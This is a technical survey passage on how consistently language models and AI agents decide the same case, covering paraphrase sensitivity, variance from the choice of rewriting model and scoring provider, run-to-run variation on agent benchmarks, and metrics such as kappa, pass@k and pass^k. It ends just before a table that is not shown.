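An edit that keeps the right answer the same does not necessarily test consistency. *JevOut* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) added natural-looking background sentences to questions without changing the correct option. One neutral sentence rarely pushed the decision model Jev to a particular wrong answer, but a deliberate search found additions that did so for 61% of the questions Jev had first answered correctly. Because such additions bring in new information, they test whether a model resists distraction, not whether it decides the same case consistently.

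*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to paraphrase test questions and discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. To check that the remaining paraphrases kept the facts, it used a language model to judge whether both versions asked for exactly the same information, and a second, smaller model to test whether each version implied the other. People who compared about 1,250 pairs agreed with these filters on 92% to 98% of them.

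*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models set priorities in decisions, used two separate models to judge each rewrite. It dropped a rewrite if either model flagged a problem with the meaning, constraints, English or amount of rewording, which left 262 of 285. *Say It Another Way* (2025) warns that paraphrases can also end up unlike what real users would write.

Strict filters probably favour paraphrases close to the original, so Faghih and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on how much answers change with wording.

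### Consumer complaints in 36 styles

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested decisions much like a refund agent's. The cases were complaints about financial companies, which the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes. For each complaint, an AI system had to choose between no action, a non-monetary correction and money. Its instructions included the rates for past complaints, of which about 66% had ended in no action, 31% in a non-monetary correction and 3% in money.

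GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, with an instruction to preserve all the facts. The styles covered every combination of two ages, three types of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. Each model then chose remedies for its own rewrites. Jev, which returns a probability for each remedy, judged both sets of rewrites, with the three options in all six possible orders.

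Priest explored 2,000 complaints, then preregistered the main hypotheses and tested them once on 1,000 new complaints, which were rewritten into 72,000 texts. The next table shows how often the same complaint, written in two styles, received different decisions about money. Priest set Jev's probability threshold so that Jev awarded money as often as the GPT model did on the same texts.

| System | Rewrites by | Texts awarded money | Pair disagreement rate | Kappa (calculated) |
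|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 0.76 |
| Jev | GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.3% | 0.79 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 0.69 |
| Jev | GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 2.6% | 0.87 |

The paper does not report the kappas, but they can be calculated from the two columns before them. A system that awarded money at random to 8.6% of texts would disagree with itself on 2 × 0.086 × 0.914 = 15.7% of pairs. GPT-4o-mini disagreed on 3.8%, so its kappa is 1 − 3.8/15.7, or about 0.76. For GPT-5-mini, the random rate would be 2 × 0.114 × 0.886 = 20.2% and the observed rate was 6.3%, so its kappa is 1 − 6.3/20.2, or about 0.69.

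AIAG's guideline for factory inspectors sets a minimum kappa of 0.75. GPT-4o-mini barely reaches it, and the 95% interval for its disagreement rate corresponds to kappas from 0.72 to 0.80. GPT-5-mini's whole interval, from 0.64 to 0.73, is below the minimum. Its rewrites don't seem to be the reason, since Jev disagreed with itself on only 2.6% of pairs from the same texts.

If a complaint in one style wins money from GPT-4o-mini, the same complaint in another style also wins money 78% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5-mini. Across all 36 styles, GPT-4o-mini's decision about money varied on 14.6% of complaints and GPT-5-mini's on 22.9%.

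Style probably doesn't explain all of this disagreement. When GPT-4o-mini judged a sample of identical texts again, it chose a different remedy for 2.8% of them. An evaluator can't subtract that figure from the 3.8%, because it counts changes among all three remedies, while the 3.8% counts only changes to or from money.

#### Why the group averages hardly moved

Complaints written in older, college-educated and higher-status styles received slightly more generous remedies. Among the groups that Priest compared on the 1,000 new complaints, the largest gap in any system's rate of awarding money was 0.47 percentage points, between college and high-school styles with GPT-4o-mini.

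The gap between groups can be small even when many more individual decisions change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. If switching styles wins money for 2% of complainants and loses it for another 1.8%, the gap between the styles is 0.2 percentage points, but 3.8% of decisions differ. The wordings in the refund study had the same kind of effect.

Priest also checked that the systems were reading the complaints. One edit added a documented bank error with a dollar loss, and another made the problem the customer's own fault. GPT-4o-mini's rate of awarding money differed by 91.5 points between these two edits. In all three systems, the effect of the facts was at least 49 times the largest gap between groups of styles.

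### What made Jev's answers vary

Jev's probabilities allow a finer comparison than a single label does. Priest measured the difference between two of Jev's results as the amount of probability that would have to move between remedies to make the results equal.

| Two results for the same complaint | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Identical text, scored twice | 0.021 |
| Identical text, options in reverse order | 0.058 |
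| Rewrites by different models, same style | 0.091 |
| Rewrites by different models, different styles | 0.092 |

Reversing the options made nearly three times as much difference as rerunning the same text, and a new paraphrase made more than four times as much. Changing the style as well made almost no further difference.

Priest then split the variance using a crossed model like the one in the refund study, but with styles, rewriting models and option orders as separate conditions. The shares below are for Jev's probability of a monetary award and exclude variance between complaints.

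| Source of variation within a complaint | Share |
|---|---|
| Which model did the rewriting | 47% |
| Complaint-by-style-by-rewriter combination | 39% |
| Option order and inference noise | 12% |
| Style effects that both rewriters shared | 1.6% |

The 47% means that Jev tended to rate all 36 of one rewriter's versions of a complaint higher, or lower, than the other rewriter's 36. The 39% comes from the way one rewriter happened to phrase one complaint in one style. Priest attributes most of it to ordinary paraphrasing, but some could be Jev really reacting to a style in only one rewriter's versions. Each rewriter produced only one text per style, so the study cannot separate these two causes.

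An evaluator who gets all the paraphrases from a single model leaves out the largest source of variation in this study, and will overstate how consistent the agent is. Priest's 95% interval for that source's share of the variation, 42% to 52%, reflects the choice of complaints. Its share elsewhere is uncertain because the study had only two rewriters, and another pair might differ more or less. Priest added the variance model and the disagreement rates after seeing the main results, so they were not among the registered tests.

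### Checking the rewrites for changed facts

Some of the disagreement would be legitimate if the rewriting models had altered facts, so Priest had two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compare the originals with the rewrites and list every factual difference that could reasonably change the remedy. Each caught at least 98% of the deliberate factual changes.

Claude and GPT-5.2 audited all 36 of GPT-4o-mini's rewrites of each of 40 complaints. With the results weighted to represent all the complaints, Claude flagged 3.3% of the rewrites and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%. At least one flagged 13.2%, and both flagged 1.8%. Their kappa on the rewrites was 0.16. They mostly flagged different ones, so the true share of rewrites that changed the case remains unclear.

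Removing the rewrites that failed the audit made little difference. On the same complaints, the share of pairs with different decisions fell from 5.0% to 4.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 3.3% to 3.0% for Jev. Jev's results cover only 40 complaints, and the interval is wide enough that changed facts could still account for almost half of the differences between its decisions.

The audit did not cover GPT-5-mini's rewrites, so part of the 47% share could come from facts that one rewriter kept and the other softened or dropped. Jev would have been right to respond to differences like these.

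### Remedies that did not steady individual decisions

Priest tried several ways to make the decisions less dependent on wording. In the first, GPT-4o-mini rewrote each text in plain, neutral English before a system judged it. This reduced GPT-4o-mini's gap between education styles by 94% and its gap between socioeconomic styles by 87%, while its response to changed facts stayed almost the same. However, it reversed two of Jev's gaps, so that younger and less educated styles came out slightly ahead.

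Standardising the text did not clearly make individual decisions steadier. With the three remedies scored as 0, 1 and 2, GPT-4o-mini's decisions on two versions of a complaint differed by an average of 0.147 before standardising and 0.138 after, a change that could be chance. Jev's average difference went from 0.084 to 0.085. Priest's explanation is that a standardising rewrite is another paraphrase, with its own arbitrary choices of wording.

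Rewriting each text in three standard styles and taking a majority vote lowered GPT-4o-mini's disagreement about money from 4.1% to 3.6% and Jev's from 2.3% to 1.9%, at three times the cost. Averaging Jev's probabilities over all six option orders lowered its disagreement only from 3.3% to 3.2%, probably because option order and inference noise together make up only 12% of the variation within a complaint. Averaging over orders therefore leaves most of that variation in place.

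When Jev simply chose its most probable remedy, its disagreement on GPT-4o-mini's rewrites was 2.5% instead of 3.3%. But it also awarded money on only 6.6% of texts, instead of 8.6%. The kappas are nearly the same (0.80 and 0.79), so the lower disagreement mostly reflects Jev awarding money less often.

The complaints came from real people, but language models wrote the styles, and Priest cautions that they are stylised versions of how groups write. The experiment also used one set of company instructions throughout, so it measures the effect of the customer's phrasing but not the effect of rewording those instructions.

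### Seven providers as appraisers

A company may also replace the model. *Same Text, Different Numbers* gave seven models from different providers the same instructions and the same transcripts of managers' answers to analysts, taken from 1,946 earnings calls that large US companies held in 2024. Each model scored every call on 13 measures, such as sentiment, political risk and the integrity of the company's culture.

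On average, 34.4% of the variance in scores came from differences between the calls. Another 33.4% came from some providers scoring consistently higher or lower than others, and the remaining 32.2% includes providers' reactions to particular calls. A factory gauge with these shares would have a measurement error of 81% of study variation, above AIAG's limit of 30%. Sentiment, the best measure, would still have an error of 51%.

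Averaging the seven providers helps, but how much depends on the use of the scores. If *C*, *P* and *R* are the variances for calls, providers and the remainder, the reliability of the average for ranking calls is:

*C* / (*C* + *R*/7)

A provider that is equally strict with every call doesn't affect the ranking, so *P* is absent. For the level of the score, its strictness does matter:

*C* / (*C* + *P*/7 + *R*/7)

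| Measure | Variance from calls | Reliability for ranking | Reliability for levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 74% | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Integrity | 13% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Specificity ratio | 4% | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Average of all 13 | 34.4% | 0.84 | 0.72 |

A change of provider could shift an agent's scores while leaving the cases in the same order. An agent that sends the riskiest tenth of cases to a person would still send the same ones, because it relies only on the ranking. But an agent that pays whenever a score passes 0.7 relies on the scores themselves, so the shift could move many cases across that line.

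The specificity ratio performed worst, although its rule was the most explicit. Models had to count names, dates, amounts of money and similar items, then divide by the number of words. The median count of items ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's. The models also miscounted the words, giving totals from about a tenth of the true number to more than twice it. Substituting the true word count raised the average rank correlation between providers from 0.23 to 0.47. A company can avoid this kind of disagreement by using an ordinary program for the arithmetic.

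Other disagreements were about definitions. In one call, managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models both cited this discussion, but OpenAI's gave a political-risk score of 0.75 and Alibaba's gave 0. Reported confidence did not help identify such conflicts, because models from different providers agreed slightly less often on calls where both reported high confidence.

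The seven models were inexpensive ones available in November 2025. Newer frontier models disagreed less, but a substantial gap remained.

### Separating prompts from runs

When each prompt is run only once, run-to-run noise gets counted as an effect of the prompt. To separate the two, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, ran 12 models 100 times on each of 10 prompts, all of which asked for uses for a plastic bottle.

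The prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, and differences between runs of the same model on the same prompt explained 11%. For the number of ideas a model produced, the prompt explained only 4% and differences between runs explained 34%, so a comparison of two prompts with one run each would mostly reflect chance.

The 36% includes the effects of prompts that a user would want to change the result, so it does not measure sensitivity to harmless rewording alone. Only four of the prompts made minor changes, such as new phrasing or spelling mistakes. Five used a deliberate strategy, such as telling the model to act as a highly creative person. By contrast, *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) crossed several models with three common prompting strategies and found that prompts contributed little variance. The share of variance due to prompts depends on the prompts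 and outcome the evaluator picks, just as the share due to appraisers in a factory study depends on the people in it.

### Measures of prompt sensitivity

AI evaluators seldom report variance components. Most of their measures describe a model's accuracy on a whole benchmark, although some count changes in individual answers.

| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Accuracy with the best prompt minus accuracy with the worst | Tends to rise with the number of prompts |
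| Standard deviation | Typical variation in accuracy between prompts | Hides answers that change in opposite directions |
| Average over paraphrases | Mean accuracy over all prompts | Contains no information about variation |
| Rank correlation | Whether two prompts put models in the same order | Depends on how far apart the models are |
| Questions with conflicting results | Share on which at least one paraphrase differs | Rises with the number of paraphrases |
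| Pairwise mismatch | Chance that two random paraphrases differ | Does not show which result is right |

The last two measures are the same as the unstable-case share and the pair disagreement rate. Faghih and colleagues report both, and call the unstable-case share the "non-determinism rate", although their study changes the wording while keeping the sampling fixed.

#### The 76-point spread

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known figure in this field. With the open model LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompts that had the same instructions and examples and varied only in layout, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation between a label and its text.

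That was an extreme case. With 10 random layouts per task, the median spread across the 53 tasks was 7.5 points. For GPT-3.5, the median spread was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56, across 320 layouts. Which model scored higher could also depend on the layout. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least two points in another layout.

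Later studies varied the wording of prompts rather than their layout. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a 2024 study of 20 models and 39 tasks found that paraphrasing instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking. Another study found a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for the chat version of LLaMA-2-70B.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring

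A scoring program can mark a correct answer wrong because the answer has an unexpected form. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that such errors account for much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and compared traditional scoring methods with a language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

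The largest difference was for the open model Gemma-2 on a set of science questions. The traditional method, which compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the options, gave accuracies from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a language model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper gives the range with the judge as 17 points, which is impossible with a standard deviation that small; 1.7 would fit.) Among the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 with the traditional method to 0.92 with the judge.

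The same paper has evidence that individual answers still changed. People checked 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and the verdict on the answer was the same every time for 73% of questions. That share was 88% on short factual questions but only 52% on graduate-level science. A language model used as the judge may also be sensitive to wording, as *JudgeSense* (2026) points out.

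*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) shows how large the effect of unreadable answers can be. Mehta gave four open models questions from seven benchmarks in five "wrappers". One asked for only the answer, another for the answer in JSON (a strict data format), and a third for reasoning followed by the answer. The next table shows the gap between the best and worst wrapper, averaged over the benchmarks.

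| Model | Gap in accuracy | Gap in readable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 points | 96.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 points | 74.3 points |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 points | 28.4 points |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 points | 0.3 points |

Phi-4's gap happens to match the 76 points from 2023, but much of it came from answers that the scoring program couldn't read. When Mehta asked for JSON, Phi-4 began 85% of its responses with a formatting mark, despite instructions not to. The program could read only 2.8% of its answers and counted the rest as wrong. Mehta also limited responses to 24 tokens, which probably cut off many answers in the reasoning-first wrapper.

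*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* sets conditions for treating prompts as interchangeable, and these wrappers don't meet them because they ask for different answer formats. Mehta's gaps therefore provide little evidence about whether a model would change its decision when somebody rephrases a question. They can still matter in practice. If a refund agent's output goes straight to a payment program that accepts only JSON, a correctly approved refund won't be paid if the output is in the wrong format. Mehta suggests software that forces the model to follow the format, which removes this failure without changing the model.

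### Stable averages and changing answers

Faghih and colleagues avoided most of these scoring problems. They let models answer freely, and on factual questions they accepted a label only when at least three of four judges agreed. To limit random variation, they had the models pick the most likely token at each step. The next table shows their results for GPT-4.1, the most accurate of their 13 models on the factual questions.

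| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Questions with conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

On SimpleQA, average accuracy changed by less than one point, yet nearly 30% of questions produced conflicting results. Gains and losses cancelled out, as with Priest's complaints. The researchers counted wrong answers and refusals to answer separately on the two factual benchmarks, so some conflicts were between a wrong answer and a refusal.

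GPT-4.1's answer to the original wording differed from its majority answer across all wordings on 13.9% of SimpleQA questions and 3.1% of GSM8K questions. This measure depends less on the number of paraphrases, which averaged about eight per question on GSM8K.

Faghih and colleagues tested whether loose paraphrases caused the changes by requiring a second judge, GPT-5, to approve each paraphrase. They conclude that the pattern remained. It did for weak models such as Llama-3 8B, whose mismatch on GSM8K fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. But GPT-4.1's mismatch fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%. Removing the doubtful paraphrases thus eliminated a third to a half of an already small effect in the stronger models. When testing better models, evaluators therefore have to check more carefully that rewording hasn't changed the case.

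The experiment also did not repeat runs of each wording, so some of the hosted GPT models' apparent sensitivity to wording may be ordinary run-to-run variation.

Results for newer models vary with the task. *AlienBench* (2026), which scores how far models' ideas depart from familiar forms, compared its original prompt with five rewordings. The median rank correlation between two wordings was 0.75 and the lowest was 0.58, so the wording affected which models looked most inventive. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* asked four models whom or what to protect first and found no statistically reliable shift in their average choices after rewording. Individual choices may still have changed, since Priest's results show that this can happen while the average stays steady.

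*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) did compare individual verdicts. Each of five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same yes-or-no moral judgment on both wordings of at least nine of ten scenarios. With only ten scenarios per model, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so the test could not distinguish an agent with Priest's disagreement rates from one that never changes its decision.

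## Agent benchmarks run many times

Developers usually compare AI agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a check for success. Many now run each task several times, mostly to get a more precise average. But as with paraphrases, the average can stay steady while individual results change.

*AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran the same agent, based on the model GLM-5.1, five times on each of 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user. The agent's overall quality index averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94 between runs. But its formal verification results varied between runs on 16 of the combinations, or half. It passed all five runs on 15 of the others and failed all five on one.

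In a benchmark, the tasks together form the instrument and the agent is the thing they measure, which reverses the roles in a gauge study. Differences between cases are the signal in a gauge study, but differences in difficulty between benchmark tasks are a source of error, because a different set of tasks would have given a different score.

### The variance of an average score

Suppose an evaluator draws *n* tasks at random from a wider set and runs the agent *T* times on each. The variance of the average score is:

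between-task variance / *n* + run variance / *nT*

The between-task variance measures how much the agent's success rate varies from task to task. The run variance is the variance among runs of the same task, averaged over the tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these "data variance" and "prediction variance", and shows that they add up to the total variance of a single result. For pass-or-fail results, the run variance is half the pair disagreement rate.

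Running each task more times reduces only the second term. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of runs, with a between-task variance of 0.14 and a run variance of 0.10, and the evaluator can do 1,000 runs in total. The last column below shows the probability of seeing both a success and a failure on a task where the agent succeeds 90% of the time.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error of the average | Chance of seeing both results |
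|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.5 points | 0% |
| 500 | 2 | 1.9 points | 18% |
| 200 | 5 | 2.8 points | 41% |
| 100 | 10 | 3.9 points | 65% |

With a budget of 1,000 runs, the best way to estimate average performance is to run 1,000 different tasks once each. But a single run of a task can't show whether a failure would happen again.

Two runs per task are enough to estimate the average disagreement rate, but checking whether a particular decision repeats takes many runs of that case. Even with ten runs, an evaluator would see no failures in about a third of the tasks that fail one time in ten.

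Draft guidance on automated benchmarks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Rabanser's group argues that repeated runs are essential for measuring consistency, and asks evaluators to report how much each task's result varies between runs.

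### Accuracy on the benchmark and beyond it

A separate NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), deals with the first term of the formula. It distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" (performance on the questions in a particular benchmark) from "generalized accuracy" (performance on the wider set of similar questions).

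For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so the between-task term disappears. In the example above, the standard error would be 1.0 point in every row, because the total number of runs is always 1,000. For generalized accuracy, the evaluator needs both terms.

The most common way to calculate the standard error is to divide the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, this method gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar questions.

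Keller and colleagues also fit a statistical model that jointly estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. They applied it to 22 AI models on three benchmarks. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions, and it separated the variation between questions from the variation within them. A group of AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables and one about formal logic. Their results on each question were more consistent for the table problems, but their success rates differed more from one table question to another, and the average score showed neither difference.

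Some evaluators report error bars that include only run-to-run variation. *RecurSciBench* (2026), which tests whether research agents can improve themselves, calculates its standard errors from the variance between runs of each task. One agent scored 0.505 in its initial state and 0.509 in an evolved state, with standard errors of 0.006 and 0.004. The difference is small enough to be chance even on these tasks, and the error bars do not include the uncertainty about whether it would hold on other tasks.

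### Comparisons between agents

Extra runs are more useful when the evaluator compares two agents on the same tasks, because differences in task difficulty partly cancel out. Wang found that in such paired comparisons, variation between runs usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, a difference between two models has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant if each model answers every problem once and the evaluator ignores the pairing. With pairing and many runs per problem, 2 to 4 points is enough.

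Adding more tasks does not remove other sources of error. An agent's performance depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) applied a crossed statistical model, much like the one for the refund study, to results from 22 agent benchmarks. They measured how reliably a benchmark ranks agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for complete agents, meaning a model together with its scaffold, but from 0.148 to 0.841 for the models themselves.

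The reason is that some models do better with one scaffold and some with another. If *M* is the variance between models, *S* is the variance of this model-by-scaffold interaction and the study covers *a* scaffolds, then even unlimited tasks can raise the reliability only to:

*M* / (*M* + *S*/*a*)

With two scaffolds and equal variances, the limit is 0.67. In the benchmarks that Hardy and colleagues studied, an unlimited number of tasks would have improved the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097.

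Leaderboards of this kind provide little information about repeatability. They rarely contained more than one run of the same combination of model, scaffold and task, so Hardy and colleagues could not separate run-to-run variation from the three-way interaction.

### Ten runs of a coding benchmark

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest experiment on repeated agent runs. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in real software and automated tests check the result. They combined three open models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, 60,000 runs in total.

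For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation. The abstract gives standard deviations above 1.5 points "even at temperature 0", which is true of three of the six combinations at that setting. The other three had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.5 points.

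With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single runs of the same agent will differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time. So if a developer runs each version of an agent once and the score rises from 31% to 33%, the new version may be no better. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a developer needs about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point improvement, and about 36 for a 1-point improvement. These figures are for a fixed set of 500 tasks, so they apply to accuracy on the benchmark and not to performance on other software problems.

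The variation in the total score also gives a rough idea of how often single results change. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, the pair disagreement rate is twice the number of tasks times the variance of the score. The model DeepSWE-preview had a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks with one scaffold, which gives a rate of 2 × 500 × 0.015² = 22.5%. So an agent whose score moves by only a point or two can change its result on more than a fifth of tasks between runs.

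The estimate is very imprecise, though, because it relies on only ten totals. The true rate could be as low as 11% or close to the 45% maximum for an agent with this success rate. An evaluator who has the results for each task can count the disagreements directly. Wang likewise recommends using question-level results instead of the spread of a few averages.

#### How the runs diverged

Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold, the median position of the first different token was 5 at temperature 1 and 56 at temperature 0.

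In one example at temperature zero, a model had to change how a program pages through results. Two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run looked in one file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

Ten runs of 500 tasks give only ten results for any one task. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) instead used a single task, with 52 runs for each pairing of coding agent and model. It also measured the finished product on a continuous scale rather than marking it pass or fail. This design can describe the variation on that task in detail, but it can't show how common such variation is on other tasks.

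### Success at least once and success every time

Benchmarks often summarise repeated runs with two statistics, both averaged over tasks. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* runs on a task succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. When *k* is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

Suppose an agent succeeds in seven out of ten runs on a task, and the evaluator wants to calculate pass@3 and pass^3. There are 120 possible sets of three runs. Only one set consists entirely of failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. Thirty-five sets consist entirely of successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%.

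Pass@*k* suits work that somebody can check and repeat, such as code with automatic tests. A refund agent normally gets one attempt at a request, and the retailer can't take back a payment just because the agent would have refused it on a second run. Pass^*k* is closer to what the retailer needs, since it gives the chance that *k* customers with the same complaint would all get the right decision. But it combines ability with repeatability, so a pass^5 of 70% could come from a perfectly repeatable agent that always fails on 30% of tasks.

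Pass@*k* minus pass^*k* is the unstable-case share for *k* runs, because a task with both successes and failures among its *k* runs counts towards pass@*k* but not pass^*k*. For two runs, this difference is also the pair disagreement rate. The last column of the next table is calculated from Bjarnason and colleagues' figures.

| Agent | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass^5 | Unstable in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
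| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym scaffold | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 37.4% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent scaffold | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 27.1% |

The paper's introduction gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but that number is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5. The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 can be much wider, as the table shows.

Both statistics change with *k*, so results for different values of *k* are not comparable, and calculating them directly requires at least *k* runs per task. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) estimates them from fewer runs. It assumes that the tasks' success rates follow a combination of simple curves, fits these curves to a few runs per task, and calculates the statistics from the fit. In its test, estimates from five runs per task closely matched the values from 80. An evaluator could use this method to predict how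 often an agent would succeed 20 times in a row, but not to identify which tasks it would fail.

### Consistency across 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues applied their consistency score to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA and τ-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated airline customer and may change bookings or issue refunds. From τ-bench, they used only the 26 airline tasks that other researchers had checked for errors. Each model ran every task five times.

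Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Overall reliability combines consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates. Agents often failed on tasks they had solved in another run. They tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order.

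#### What the consistency score measures

The score for a task with success rate *p* is a rescaled pair disagreement rate:

(2*p* − 1)² = 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) = 1 − 2 × [2*p*(1 − *p*)]

The expression in square brackets is the pair disagreement rate, so the score is 1 minus twice that rate. An agent whose results differ in 10% of pairs has a consistency of 0.8.

Putting the observed share of successes into the formula underestimates disagreement, as before, and so inflates the score. An agent that tosses a coin has a true consistency of 0, but five tosses seldom divide evenly and can never do so exactly. The possible results are:

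| Successes in five runs | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1/16 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 5/16 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 10/16 | 0.04 |

The average score is 0.0625 + 0.1125 + 0.025 = 0.2. In general, a coin-tossing agent scores 1/*K* on average with *K* runs, so scores from studies with different numbers of runs are not directly comparable. With five runs, an evaluator can correct a published score by multiplying it by 5, subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. This turns 0.8 into 0.75 and the coin-tossing agent's average of 0.2 into 0.

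Rabanser and colleagues say they use the biased variance. This bias makes agents look more consistent, so it can't explain their finding of low consistency.

The dependence on accuracy is a bigger problem for comparing models. An appendix describes the score as divided by the largest variance possible at a given accuracy, but the formula always divides by 0.25, the largest variance at any accuracy. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every task therefore scores 0.81, the same as one that fails 95% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. But some of the smaller models may have failed more consistently, as GPT-4o did on GAIA's hardest questions in the study by Mustahsan and colleagues. Rabanser and colleagues give a similar explanation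 for models that were more consistent on harder tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero for nine of the 15 models. The other six were reasoning models, which did not offer this setting and ran at their providers' defaults. Their results probably include random sampling that was absent from the other nine, so a direct comparison may understate how consistent reasoning models could be.

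#### Paraphrases and faults

The same study tested five paraphrases of each task, some with typing errors and abbreviations, and separately simulated faults such as timeouts and server errors. It also changed the format of the data agents received. For each test, it divided accuracy under the changed conditions by the original accuracy and capped the result at 1.

Most models scored close to 1 under faults and format changes, but their sensitivity to paraphrasing varied widely. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but not with small changes in wording. This may be partly because the fault test was mild. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, but in the published pseudocode the test software then retries up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls would end in an error that the agent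 had to handle.

A ratio of accuracies is also a weak test of reproducibility, because new failures and new successes cancel out. The evaluator would need to compare results task by task, as both Priest and Faghih et al. did.

### Agents that operate a computer

Computer-use agents work from screenshots and control the mouse and keyboard. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested several on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks. In ten runs of each task, an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but every time on only about 36%. On about 42% of tasks, therefore, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

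Removing randomness from the model did not make results consistent between runs. The researchers ran three smaller open models at temperature zero with batch invariance, which had made every output identical in Suzuki's experiment. One of the models, OpenCUA, succeeded in 25.9% of runs, but it succeeded in all three runs on only 18.0% of tasks. This was an improvement over random sampling for OpenCUA, but another model became less reliable.

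The probable cause is that the computer itself does not behave identically each time. In an example from *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), an agent opens a "Save As" window that is missing from the first screenshot but appears in the next, although the agent did nothing in between. If a screenshot comes slightly earlier or later, even a deterministic model receives a different input.

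Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also rewrote unclear instructions to state what the scoring program would check. The next table shows numbers for the original instructions before each slash and for the clarified ones after it.

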